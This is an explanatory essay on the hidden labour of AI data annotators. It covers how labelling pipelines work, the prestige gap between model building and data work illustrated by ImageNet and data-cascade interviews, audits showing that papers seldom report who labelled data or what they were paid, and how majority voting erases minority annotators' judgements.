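# Why data annotation is hidden behind model-centric views of AI, and what that means for the people who label data

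## What do data annotators do, and in what sense is their work hidden?

Data annotation is the work of adding human judgements to data so that developers can use it to train or test an AI model. A person might draw a box around a cyclist in a photograph, or write a page of medical advice for a chatbot to imitate. Machine-learning models learn patterns from examples, and for many purposes someone must first decide what each example represents. The people who do this for pay are called annotators or labellers. "Data workers" is a wider term that also includes people who produce the raw data or check a finished system's output.

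Public accounts of AI seldom discuss data annotators at length. Even an industry-friendly study, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), describes annotation as "frequently underappreciated" compared with models and data centres. Critics go further and call the work hidden or invisible. It is not obvious what they mean, since hundreds of companies sell annotation openly and the work is not hidden from the people who do it.

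### From categories to a released file

Suppose a news site needs tens of thousands of labelled comments to train a filter that catches abusive ones.

The site's product team, or a research group working for it, may choose two categories for comments ("abusive" and "acceptable") or six, with threats kept separate from insults. Annotators can't record anything that has no category, such as their view that a comment is sarcastic. The same people who choose the categories usually write the instructions, which include examples and rulings on awkward cases, such as a commenter who quotes a slur to object to it. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Data Work* that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most of these instructions, which then tend to be treated as indisputable.

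Next, the requester (the firm that posts the tasks), or an outsourcing firm acting for it, recruits workers. It sets entry conditions, such as language, country or a record of approved work, and often requires a test. Candidates label some comments for which the team has already fixed the answers, and those who match often enough get in. Because the test measures agreement with the team, it screens out careless workers but may also exclude people who understand an insult better than the team does.

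The requester also decides how many people judge each comment, say five, all working alone. Labeling is the only step at which annotators decide anything, and they decide one comment at a time. If three of them mark a comment as abusive and two do not, someone has to settle the disagreement. An engineer may keep the majority label and discard the other two answers, or a senior reviewer may rule on split cases; some teams keep all five answers. Finally, the team drops the comments it considers unusable, sets part of the rest aside for testing, and releases a file, either to the public or only to its own engineers. In the simplest kind of file, each row holds a comment and a label. Developers then use the label as ground truth, meaning they treat it as correct when they train or score a model.

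This division of powers is not technically necessary. Gao and colleagues held workshops where journalists and activists annotated news coverage of gender-related violence in several languages, and they made discussion among the participants part of the method. But to produce a usable dataset, the group had to limit the context it considered and work towards what the researchers call a "tactical consensus".

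### Where the judgements go

Vision systems still use traditional labels, which annotators make by outlining objects in images and tracking them through video. Other annotators transcribe speech, tag sounds, or mark anomalies in sensor readings, such as a spike in a heart-rate trace.

Workers write example answers that developers train a chatbot to imitate. For human feedback training, workers also compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They usually fit the scores by assuming that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. The developers then adjust the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The annotators' preferences therefore shape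 every reply, but users never see the labels.

Some work, such as a legal memo, has no answer that a program could check. A lawyer can instead write a grading rubric that, for example, gives points for the right statute and deducts them for an invented case. Another model may then use the rubric to mark thousands of memos, which applies a few hours of the lawyer's judgement to all of them but leaves the lawyer further removed from any single mark. Developers also want records of skilled people at work. Oxford Economics mentions recordings of people debugging code or switching between applications, which are used to train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with several steps.

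Annotators' work continues after a model is trained. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by a union of Alphabet workers and an advocacy group, quotes Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through the vendor Telus. Gill sees the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them. Others do red-teaming, which means provoking a model with hostile prompts to find out whether it produces biased, false or toxic output. Technology companies are no longer the only customers. The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026) also lists banks, insurers, healthcare and defence agencies.

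In the most extreme cases, customers are buying human judgement. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes workers in Madagascar who watch camera feeds day and night and flag anomalies, while the customer believes the camera is "smart".

### Who annotators work for, and how many there are

On microwork platforms, requesters post very small tasks, which anyone admitted to the platform can take on as an independent contractor paid per task. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, is the best-known example. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and Appen instead employ or contract workers and sell their work to AI developers. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* uses public sources to identify at least 30 intermediaries of both kinds serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

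The two arrangements overlap. Microsoft runs its own platform, UHRS, but workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker, which handle registration and payment. GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

More recently, companies such as Mercor have begun recruiting doctors, lawyers or programmers as expert contractors for single projects. Their legal position often resembles that of platform workers, and Silva classifies Mercor as a crowdwork platform. Education doesn't cleanly separate the two groups either. In Oxford Economics' survey, 84% of US annotators held at least a bachelor's degree, as did 70% of the Egyptian platform workers surveyed in *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025). Expert contractors differ in getting tasks because of their degrees.

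Nobody knows how many data workers there are. The most widely circulated figure, 154 to 435 million, comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*. It covers online gig workers of every kind, including web designers who find clients online, as the sociologist Casilli (2023) explains in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* RESET's *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* nonetheless gives it as the number of people who curate and label data for AI. The lower number is based on web scraping and website traffic, and the World Bank notes that it leaves out China. The higher number comes from a survey in 17 countries, and only 132.5 million of those 435 million are "main" gig workers, who work substantial hours or earn a good part of their income from gigs.

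Estimates that focus more closely on annotation also differ. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, puts the number in the "millions", including content moderators. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the makers of the large general-purpose models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of workers. Oxford Economics estimates that in 2024 the industry gave earning opportunities to nearly 200,000 people in the United States alone, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk.

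Much of the spread comes from counting different things. Registered accounts outnumber active workers, and one person may hold accounts on several platforms. Oxford Economics corrects for this, but a simple sum of platform figures would not. Hours also matter, because the Egyptian respondents averaged 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and at that rate it takes more than three people to fill one 40-hour job. It is also uncertain which tasks count as part of the work. Raymond and colleagues include people paid to watch videos or like posts, because the resulting clicks train recommendation systems.

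AI developers could resolve much of the uncertainty about how many people annotate data, but Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. The available estimates come from interested parties. Scale AI, an annotation company with an interest in a high estimate, commissioned the one by Oxford Economics. Still, if the Oxford Economics figure for the US is even roughly right, "tens of thousands" is too low for annotators worldwide, and several hundred thousand is a cautious minimum.

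### Three ways for work to be invisible

The term "invisible work" is older than the data annotation industry. According to *Mechanisms of invisibility* (Hatton, 2017), the sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels coined it in the mid-1980s for women's unpaid housework and volunteering, and scholars have since applied it to many kinds of labour without agreeing on what it means.

In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss start from the premise that "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." People recognise work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count is open to negotiation. One of their examples is a convent where nuns too old to scrub floors, some of them bedridden, say prayers requested by sick and needy believers. The convent can see the waiting list for prayers shrink and values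 this as work, though people elsewhere might see the nuns as useless old women.

*Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), a German collection of Star's papers, reprints the full essay in translation. The essay sets out three ways in which work becomes hidden.

An employer may see the work, or its product, without treating the worker as a person. Star and Strauss call this "creating a non-person", and their example is domestic service. The sociologist Judith Rollins took jobs as a maid for research, and found that no employer who saw her sweating and exhausted ever suggested a break. In annotation, the requester receives usable labels from a worker identified by an account number. Gill, the search rater, says companies treat data workers as "just little more than employee ID numbers".

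Work can also be hidden even when everybody sees the worker, because people take it for granted. Star and Strauss give the example of nurses, much of whose labour is lost under the general heading of "care". Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, finds a parallel on Mechanical Turk, where the tasks that workers submit are visible but the training, the searching and the trouble with payments are not. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) cites a study by Toxtli and colleagues, who built a browser plug-in to measure this unseen work and found that it took up nearly a third of Mechanical Turk workers' time. The parallel with nursing is loose, though, because patients meet their nurse, whereas a requester on Mechanical Turk sees little more of the worker than an account.

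In the third category, both worker and work disappear behind "abstracted and manipulated indicators", and Star and Strauss distinguish two cases. In the first, managers with no first-hand experience of the workplace judge the work by numbers taken from it. Egyptian annotators told Raymond and colleagues that ratings, statistics and task histories had come to stand for their professional identity. One asked whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree, because some workers suspect that degrees hurt their chances of getting tasks. In the second, buyers far from where the product is made, including anyone who uses a chatbot, see neither the labour nor the people who do it.

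The researcher Noopur Raval has challenged the whole literature by asking to whom the work is invisible, a question that Casilli takes up, as do Williams and Miceli. An Egyptian annotator on UHRS may be unknown to Microsoft's customers but well known to fellow workers; one respondent had started some twenty Facebook and WhatsApp groups for them. Casilli also objects that every job has parts that nobody watches. A lawyer, for example, appears before a judge but also spends hours putting papers in files. Casilli therefore prefers to speak of "inconspicuous production", a share of hidden work within all occupations, instead of a class of invisible occupations. This is partly right, since engineers who build models also do a great deal of dull work that no one sees. But unseen hours alone cannot explain why the engineers are named on the paper and the annotators are not.

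### Low prestige, a missing name, bad treatment

Writers on data work tend to combine three claims under the word "invisible". The first is that annotation has low prestige, bringing less credit, poorer careers and less respect than building models. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) makes this claim when it calls data work underappreciated "at a structural level" in AI. The second is that annotators are missing from the papers, dataset descriptions and product announcements that explain how a system was made. The third is that annotators are badly treated in terms of pay, security and exposure to harmful material.

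An annotator can be absent from the record, have low standing or be treated badly without the other two being true. A hospital consultant who writes grading rubrics for a good fee under a confidentiality agreement is absent from the record but suffers neither low standing nor bad treatment. Students who label data at a fair wage may be named in a paper's acknowledgements but get no credit for it from hiring committees. The Kenyan workers who sorted descriptions of murder and child abuse for less than $2 an hour, for the company behind ChatGPT, have featured in news reports around the world because they were treated badly.

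The claims also need different evidence. Evidence about prestige comes from what researchers choose to work on and what conferences and employers reward. Checking whether annotators are missing from the record requires reading it. Evidence about treatment comes from wages, contracts and health, and showing that hiding the work makes treatment worse would require a comparison with similar work that is not hidden. GIZ describes an "unacknowledged and hidden workforce" whose labour is "systematically undervalued". Here "unacknowledged" concerns the record, while "undervalued" may refer to prestige or to pay, and proving one of these claims would not prove the others.

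## Does AI research rank model building above data work, and why?

The best-known evidence that AI research ranks model building above data work comes from interviews with people who build AI systems. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 of them between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each, for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). The researchers worked at Google but recruited participants from startups, universities and large companies. Twenty-three participants lived in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States and 14 were in Africa, including ten in Nigeria. All of them applied AI to problems where a wrong answer can hurt somebody, such as diagnosing cancer, deciding on loans or predicting where poachers will strike.

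The study's title quotes a participant who worked on healthcare in India. Participants described building models as the way to advance their careers. New models lead to publications and citations, which make researchers stronger candidates for jobs and research residencies. Improving a dataset takes a long time, and employers find it hard to track and seldom reward it. Many clients and funders also did not want to pay for careful data collection and annotation, yet they expected "magic" from the finished system, so some teams tuned their models to impress in demonstrations.

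This is direct testimony about prestige, but Sambasivan and colleagues don't quantify it, and the study's well-known percentages measure something else.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". These cascades leave a team with technical debt, meaning flaws that it must repair later. In one example, developers trained models to detect disease using clean images of eyes, and the models failed in use because of specks of dust on the images. Forty-nine participants (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) had experienced two or more.

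The interviewers traced the cascades to four triggers. The table shows the share of participants who reported each one. The shares overlap because participants could report several.

| Trigger | All | India | Africa | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle contact with the physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
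| Conflicting reward systems | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Some failures arose when teams trained models on clean data and then used them in messier physical conditions. A road-safety team in India found that its system could stop detecting traffic violations if the weather moved a camera even slightly. Such failures took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years.

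Developers who lacked expertise in the subject did damage when they decided on their own which records to discard or which labels were correct. A conservation team in India built a model to predict poaching, but local patrollers disputed the locations it picked once it was in use. Most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. Poor documentation caused more mundane problems. A medical robotics team in the United States lost four months of data because collaborators had changed its format without understanding the context.

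Cascades caused by conflicting rewards are the kind most closely related to prestige. Nurses, patrollers and farmers often collected data on top of their ordinary jobs, without adequate extra pay. One community health worker in India told a startup founder that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data was good or bad. Managers at partner organisations could gain joint publications and media attention from the same projects. Eight of the 14 participants in Africa reported cascades of this kind, compared with two of the 16 in the United States, though the groups are too small to support strong conclusions about either region.

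The 92% figure counts data problems, and some of these, such as cameras moving in the wind, would occur even if the field valued data work. Showing that low prestige causes cascades would require comparing these teams with others that do reward data work, and the interviews contain no such comparison. Sambasivan and colleagues also did not set out to interview labellers. Their participants were technical leads, founders and developers, so a complaint that data work brings no promotion is often about an engineer's own hours of collecting and cleaning, which is a different problem from that of an annotator paid per task.

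### ImageNet

The history of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, covers a longer period and takes in the labellers as well.

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007 as a new assistant professor at Princeton. She thought that programs recognised objects badly because they had seen too few examples. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that most people in computer vision were then concentrating on algorithms. The most popular dataset for the task covered only 20 kinds of object. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked* (Schwarz, 2025), an article on the university's website, quotes Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student: "Prestige comes from building models." Russakovsky added that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting.

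Li's colleagues discouraged her. One mentor said that she had taken the idea "way too far", according to her memoir, which is cited in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Li also recalled a respected mentor warning that she might have trouble getting tenure. The transcript comes from flyingpenguin's *"Audacity" of AI Researcher Immorality*, a blog post bitterly hostile to Li. However, an interviewer for Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* (2023) also raised the discouragement from respected mentors, and Li did not dispute it.

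The tenure warning is weaker evidence of a prestige hierarchy than Russakovsky's remark, which concerns what people found interesting rather than what they thought feasible. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that senior faculty thought the project too ambitious for a junior professor. They might have said the same about an equally risky model. The warning also did not come true. Li was close to tenure at Princeton in 2009 when she chose to move to Stanford and restart her tenure clock, according to Entrepreneur's *The 'Godmother of AI' Says Young Workers Are Making a Common Career*.

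Li first turned to undergraduates for the labelling. The plan assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, and about three people to check every image. At two images a second, Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, the slides of a 2017 talk, put the labour at roughly

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds,

or 19 years for one person who never stopped. The team then discovered Mechanical Turk, where it hired 49,000 workers from 167 countries. The lab could afford to have three people look at each of the 14 million images in the final dataset, according to Understanding AI. That implies at least 42 million judgements, an average of more than 850 per worker, before counting the images that workers rejected.

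In 2009 a leading computer-vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper as a poster, so Fei-Fei Li's team stood beside a printed summary and waited for passers-by. Li found this an anticlimax. But most accepted papers at such conferences are posters, so the decision suggests indifference to the dataset more than contempt.

The team turned a subset of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories into an annual contest to attract users. The first two winners barely improved on existing methods. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network later known as AlexNet. Its five guesses included the right answer for 85% of images, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company the three had set up.

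By 2017 the AlexNet paper, which describes the best-known model trained on ImageNet, had 13,259 citations. Li and Deng's slides give 4,386 and 2,847 for ImageNet, apparently for the original paper and a later one about the contest, so AlexNet had nearly twice as many as both together. Still, few papers in any field reach 4,000 citations, and *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) lists the dataset among the most cited for training image classifiers. Once ImageNet had proved useful, its designers did very well. Five organisers of the contest shared a prize at a European computer-vision conference in 2016. Russakovsky and Jia Deng, the first author of the 2009 paper, are now professors at Princeton, and Li belongs to the US national academies of engineering and medicine.

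The people who checked the images received little of this credit. Li and Deng's slides end with a list of 34 contributors, friends and advisers, followed by one line for "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". A slide can't fit 49,000 names, and a requester seldom knows them anyway, but no worker could use this collective thanks to get a job. Hanna and colleagues ask whether these workers received full recognition and fair pay, and don't settle the question.

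The ranking therefore places models above datasets, and the people who design a dataset above the people who label it. ImageNet's success raised the status of datasets relative to models, but not the status of labellers. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) proposes that conferences welcome research on data and that organisations reward employees for collecting, labelling and cleaning it. Crowd workers are not employees and do not submit papers, so these changes might not help them either.

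### What researchers praise in print

Interviews and memoirs depend on what people remember and choose to tell. Two studies looked at published papers instead.

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton gathered about 500 computer-vision datasets and analysed 114 of the publications that introduced them. They coded what the writers said about their methods, what makes data desirable and the people involved. They concluded that dataset creators value efficiency over care, universality over attention to context, impartiality over openness about their own standpoint, and model work over data work. The last finding is surprising because the creators were writing about datasets, so they had more reason than most researchers to discuss in detail how they made their data.

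Researchers may have taken great care over their labels without mentioning it, though, because papers have page limits and researchers fill the space with what they expect reviewers to reward. The study is therefore good evidence of the field's standards but weaker evidence of what particular researchers believe or do.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers line by line and noted every quality that the writers presented as a merit. The papers came from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and were published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts*. Birhane and colleagues found 59 values. The most frequent included performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty.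 Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

Care in collecting or labelling data is not among those leading values. But Birhane and colleagues did not set out to compare model work with data work, and a dataset can also be novel or help a model generalise. They also sampled papers that were already highly cited, so their study shows which values appear in successful papers but cannot show whether equally good papers about data went unread. Both studies, like the interviews, describe the field before chatbots changed what companies were willing to pay for data.

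### Why models get the credit

Shared contests are one cause. Let S(m, D) be the score of a model m that has trained on data D, with everyone using the same test images. In the ImageNet contest all entrants received the same training data, as Li and Krishna explain. The difference between two entries,

S(m₁, D) − S(m₂, D),

could then come only from the model, the way its makers trained it, and the machines they used. To see what the dataset contributed, someone would have to train one model on two datasets and work out S(m, D) − S(m, D′). The contest gave no prize for that. There is a good reason to fix the data, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better method or from better examples. A side effect is that the data drops out of the comparison, however much it contributes to every score.

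The labellers' judgements are even less visible, because they are treated as the correct answers. Li and Krishna report that the contest ended after the best models reached 97.3% accuracy, which they call superhuman because human accuracy was about 95%. An answer counted as correct when it matched a label that people had checked, so the models matched other people's labels more often than a human test-taker did.

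Contest results also helped researchers' careers. Hanna and colleagues observe that those who built the best-performing methods on ImageNet went on to prestigious positions in companies and universities. Li's team had started the contest to promote the dataset, and it worked, with entries rising from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016. The contest also gave researchers who wanted to build a reputation a reason to work on models.

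A related cause is that improvements to a model are easier to measure than careful data work. Developers have standard measures of how well a model fits its data, such as accuracy, but Sambasivan and colleagues found no equally accepted measure of how well data represents the world. Participants in their study often relied on the model's score as a sign that the data was sound. The poaching case shows why this fails. Suppose a team sets aside a fifth of its records of past attacks to test the model. If the records leave out most attacks, so does the test, and the model can score very well while sending patrols to the wrong places.

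Teams can check labels by measuring how often two annotators agree, or whether one annotator gives the same answer twice, but participants often lacked the time or the experts to do this. Bad data can also take years to cause a visible failure, and by then the developer who published a high score may have moved to a better job.

Education adds to the effect. AI courses rely on small, clean practice datasets prepared by someone else, and students compete to fit models to them. Participants told Sambasivan and colleagues that their computer science courses had not taught them how to design data collection, write a labelling task or train the people who do it. "In real life, we never see clean data," said one who worked on healthcare in West Africa. Yet 74% of participants had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared. Someone who has studied models for years without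 studying annotation may easily conclude that annotation needs no study. Sambasivan and colleagues did not test this inference, but it would help to explain why participants tended to see data as "operations".

The remaining cause is an old idea about what counts as science. A method that applies everywhere seems scientific, while labelling one hospital's scans seems like a local chore. Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton found this preference for the universal even among people who make datasets, and the anthropologist Lilly Irani has described a similar line between "innovative" and "menial" labour. The same preference favours general methods over expert knowledge. Frederick Jelinek, who worked on speech recognition, supposedly joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. The joke had some truth, since statistical methods with plenty of data did beat rules that linguists wrote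 by hand. Sambasivan and colleagues answer that the quantity of data alone brought the easy early gains but is no longer enough for subjective problems and rare cases.

### Boyle's assistants and the ENIAC programmers

Historians of science have found similar rankings that long predate machine learning. In *The Invisible Technician* (1989), Steven Shapin studied the laboratory of Robert Boyle, the 17th-century natural philosopher. Boyle's paid assistants worked the air pump, watched the instruments and recorded results, but his published accounts rarely name them. Shapin argues that this was partly because Boyle's contemporaries located knowledge in the master's thinking and treated the assistants' work as mere skill, and partly because the assistants, as servants, lacked a gentleman's standing to vouch for a fact. Denis Papin was an exception. Boyle acknowledged that Papin carried out many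 of the later experiments and wrote up much of the record.

Jennifer Light's *When Computers Were Women* (1999) is about ENIAC, an early electronic computer funded by the US Army during the Second World War. Nearly 200 women worked at the University of Pennsylvania as "computers", calculating artillery tables by hand. Six of them later programmed ENIAC, which meant working out its circuits and setting its cables and switches for each problem. Their employers classified this work as clerical, and in 1946 newspapers praised the machine and the male engineers who had built it. Programming later became a well-paid profession dominated by men.

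The ENIAC case is relevant to annotation because the programming was difficult but still had low status. Employers gave the work to women partly because they expected it to be routine. A job's low status is therefore poor evidence that it needs little skill, though this doesn't mean that every low-status job is difficult. Programming ENIAC took months of study, whereas the ImageNet team planned on a worker taking half a second to decide whether a picture showed a German shepherd.

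### Does model work deserve more credit?

Ranking model building above data work may be fair. Good model builders may be rarer than good data workers and may work on harder problems. One method can also be used in thousands of projects, while a set of labels may be useful in only one.

The most persuasive of these arguments is that models are easier to reuse than datasets. One US participant in Sambasivan and colleagues' study trained a clean-energy model on satellite images of the American Northeast, and could not apply it to the target region because the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. The general technique would have been easier to reuse there than the images. But some datasets are reused widely. Li and Krishna say that almost every computer-vision method now starts from a model trained on ImageNet, including methods for tasks its designers did not have in mind. If reuse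 earns credit, ImageNet deserved as much credit as any model of its time.

Defenders of ranking model building above data work can point out that ImageNet eventually received a great deal of recognition. In 2007 nobody knew whether algorithms could make use of so many images, so colleagues could doubt the project without looking down on data work. But those who asked why a dataset would be interesting already had an example in Fei-Fei Li's earlier dataset, Caltech 101. It had only about 9,000 images, and other researchers had already adopted it to train and compare their models.

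Model builders with unfashionable ideas also struggled. Hinton moved between four institutions from 1976 to 1986 while looking for an academic home for his work on neural networks, and the approach was out of favour again by 2008. Prestige went to models that people already believed in, so part of the resistance to ImageNet may have been ordinary caution about unproven ideas.

The argument that model building deserves more credit because it is rarer is weaker in this case. Understanding AI points out that AlexNet differed little in design from networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s. The network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Faster chips and a large enough dataset made AlexNet possible, and ImageNet was the only dataset of its kind. Training a network that large on two graphics cards was still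 a considerable feat of engineering, and nobody else had entered one in the contest.

A fair test would match datasets and models that were about equally difficult to make and equally useful to others, then check whether the people who made them got the same jobs, grants and promotions. Neither Sambasivan and colleagues nor the two studies of published papers tried this. Their evidence supports the claim that practitioners see a ranking and respond to it, but it cannot show how much of the ranking reflects merit rather than habit, or how large the gap in rewards is.

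If credit should follow the difference that one person makes, each of ImageNet's 49,000 workers earned very little, because another would have checked the same pictures, whereas ImageNet would not have existed without Li. This seems a fair reason to deny each labeller individual fame, but not to deny credit to the group, without which the checking would have taken 19 years. The argument also applies only to work that almost anyone can do. Li and Krishna note that a team cannot build a high-quality medical dataset on Mechanical Turk, because the expertise is scarce and expensive. If scarcity and difficulty explained the ranking, specialists who label data should have nearly the same status as engineers. But Sambasivan and colleagues found that developers mostly brought such experts in to collect data or to find out what had gone wrong, and seldom as partners from beginning to end.

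## How do research papers and datasets leave the labellers out?

Even researchers who care far more about their model than their data can state in a sentence or two who labelled the data, what training the labellers had and what they earned. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) checked how often researchers do this. The team chose papers in which researchers trained a program to classify tweets, for instance as hate speech. Most were preprints, which often have not been peer reviewed. Five students read each of 164 papers separately and met to settle their disagreements, and at least two team members then rechecked every paper. In 74 of the papers, researchers had collected new labels from people.

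The follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), looked beyond Twitter to a random sample of 200 papers from nearly 26,000 in the life sciences, physical sciences, social sciences and humanities. Forty-five of the 200 papers involved new human labels. The table shows how many papers in each audit gave no information on each point.

| No information on | Tweet papers (74) | Papers across disciplines (45) |
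|---|---|---|
| Who labelled the data | 24% | 42% |
| Training for labellers | 85% | 84% |
| Instructions to labellers | 47% | 49% |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 46% | 69% |

Pay was the least reported detail. None of the eleven tweet papers that used crowdworkers mentioned what the workers earned. In the follow-up, none of the 45 papers reported a payment in money. Of these, 31 (69%) gave no information about compensation. In another ten the labellers were the paper's own authors, and in four they were unpaid.

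The first audit also interpreted papers generously. Geiger and colleagues took "we labelled", with no further detail, to mean that the authors had done the work, and they accepted any claim that the labellers were experts. In the follow-up, 103 papers used new or existing human labels, and 39 of those did not explicitly state that people had made them. Many of the 39 took diagnoses from medical records, so even high-status labellers, in this case doctors, can go unmentioned.

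### Has reporting improved?

Reporting on labellers has improved, but more slowly since 2022. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025. A language model read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. On 41 papers also coded by hand, the model matched the human coders' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other.

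Researchers reported where the annotators came from for 90.4% of tasks and how many items the annotators labelled for 86.0%. They described training for only 18.7%, gave the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0%, and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. They also often left out the annotators' pay.

The 90.4% figure probably overstates how often papers in the field say who did the work. A paper counted if it used a word such as "students" or "crowdworkers", and the audit covered papers that mention annotation or human evaluation in their title or abstract, which probably describe it more fully than most. The model also agreed with the human coders about recruitment in only 59% of tasks, although some of the disagreements may be about which group did the work rather than whether the paper named one.

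To track reporting over time, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that applied. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and made a small jump in 2022, when the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist on responsible research. After that it rose more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist substantially improved reporting straight away, and suggest that it may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

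A change in the mix of papers may also explain part of why scores levelled off, but it cannot explain all of it. Many more researchers now hire people to judge the output of models, and they describe those people less fully than researchers who build datasets do. However, scores levelled off for both kinds of work at about the same time.

In all three audits, few papers reported training for labellers (15%, 16% and 19%). The audits cover different fields, so the small rise is weak evidence of change over time. The newest audit also used a looser definition of training, which included earlier practice with the annotation tool, and it covered a field that had scored comparatively well in Geiger and colleagues' first study.

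### Page limits and privacy

Conference papers have strict length limits, and Geiger and colleagues point out that some researchers may have described their labellers and then cut the passage at a reviewer's request. Their follow-up, which scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed about labelling, is consistent with this. Journal articles averaged 0.53 and conference papers 0.31.

Lack of space is a poor reason for a paper to leave out what labellers were paid, since a wage takes half a line. The papers in the 2026 audit averaged 17 pages and nearly always gave the number of items. Space is a fair reason to leave a long manual out of the main text, as one set of guidelines for marking names and other entities in English runs to 72 single-spaced pages.

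Privacy is a better reason for some omissions. Someone who labels extremist posts may not want the people who wrote the posts to know who labelled them. In a team of three, an age and a nationality may be enough to identify somebody, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive details they do not need. Removing names does not always make annotators anonymous. Geva, Goldberg and Berant found that they could predict which annotator had written particular examples in widely used language datasets.

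Privacy cannot explain why papers omit hourly rates, headcounts or descriptions of the training, because these identify nobody. It also cannot explain why researchers leave out people who would like to be named. The undergraduates who read papers for Geiger's two audits worked for course credit and are named as co-authors. Co-authorship would be hard to arrange for ImageNet's 49,000 workers, but it is easy with a team of six.

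None of the three audits checked whether papers name their labellers, so a paper could get a perfect score without crediting anyone outside the research team.

### How majority voting removes people

A dataset can also leave out what the labellers thought. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 comments as abusive or acceptable, and 200 comments split three to two. A file with only the majority labels drops

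200 × 2 = 400

dissenting judgements from those comments. That is 8% of the 5,000 judgements the workers made, but 40% of their judgements on the comments they found hardest to agree on.

The effect of leaving out the 400 dissenting judgements depends on who made them. If they are mostly mistakes, spread evenly over all the annotators, the file is better without them. But the loss is serious if two of the five people who judge each comment belong to a minority that the comments mock, and in all 200 contested cases those two call the comment abusive while the other three call it acceptable. The file then lists all 200 comments as acceptable, so a model that accepts them all gets a perfect score on them, and nobody who opens the file can tell that the minority annotators objected every time.

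The usual defence of merging is that it reduces error, and for many tasks this is correct. If each annotator independently gives the right answer 80% of the time, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Five fairly careful people can therefore label bicycles very well. The calculation holds only if a right answer exists and people make their mistakes independently.

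When annotators disagree because of who they are, majority voting works against the smaller group. Suppose 30% of the available annotators belong to a group whose members all find a certain comment abusive, while everyone else finds it acceptable. The group will have a majority in about 16% of random panels of five, but in only about 2% of panels of 25. Adding annotators is a standard way to reduce error, but here it makes the minority's view even less likely to be recorded in the dataset.

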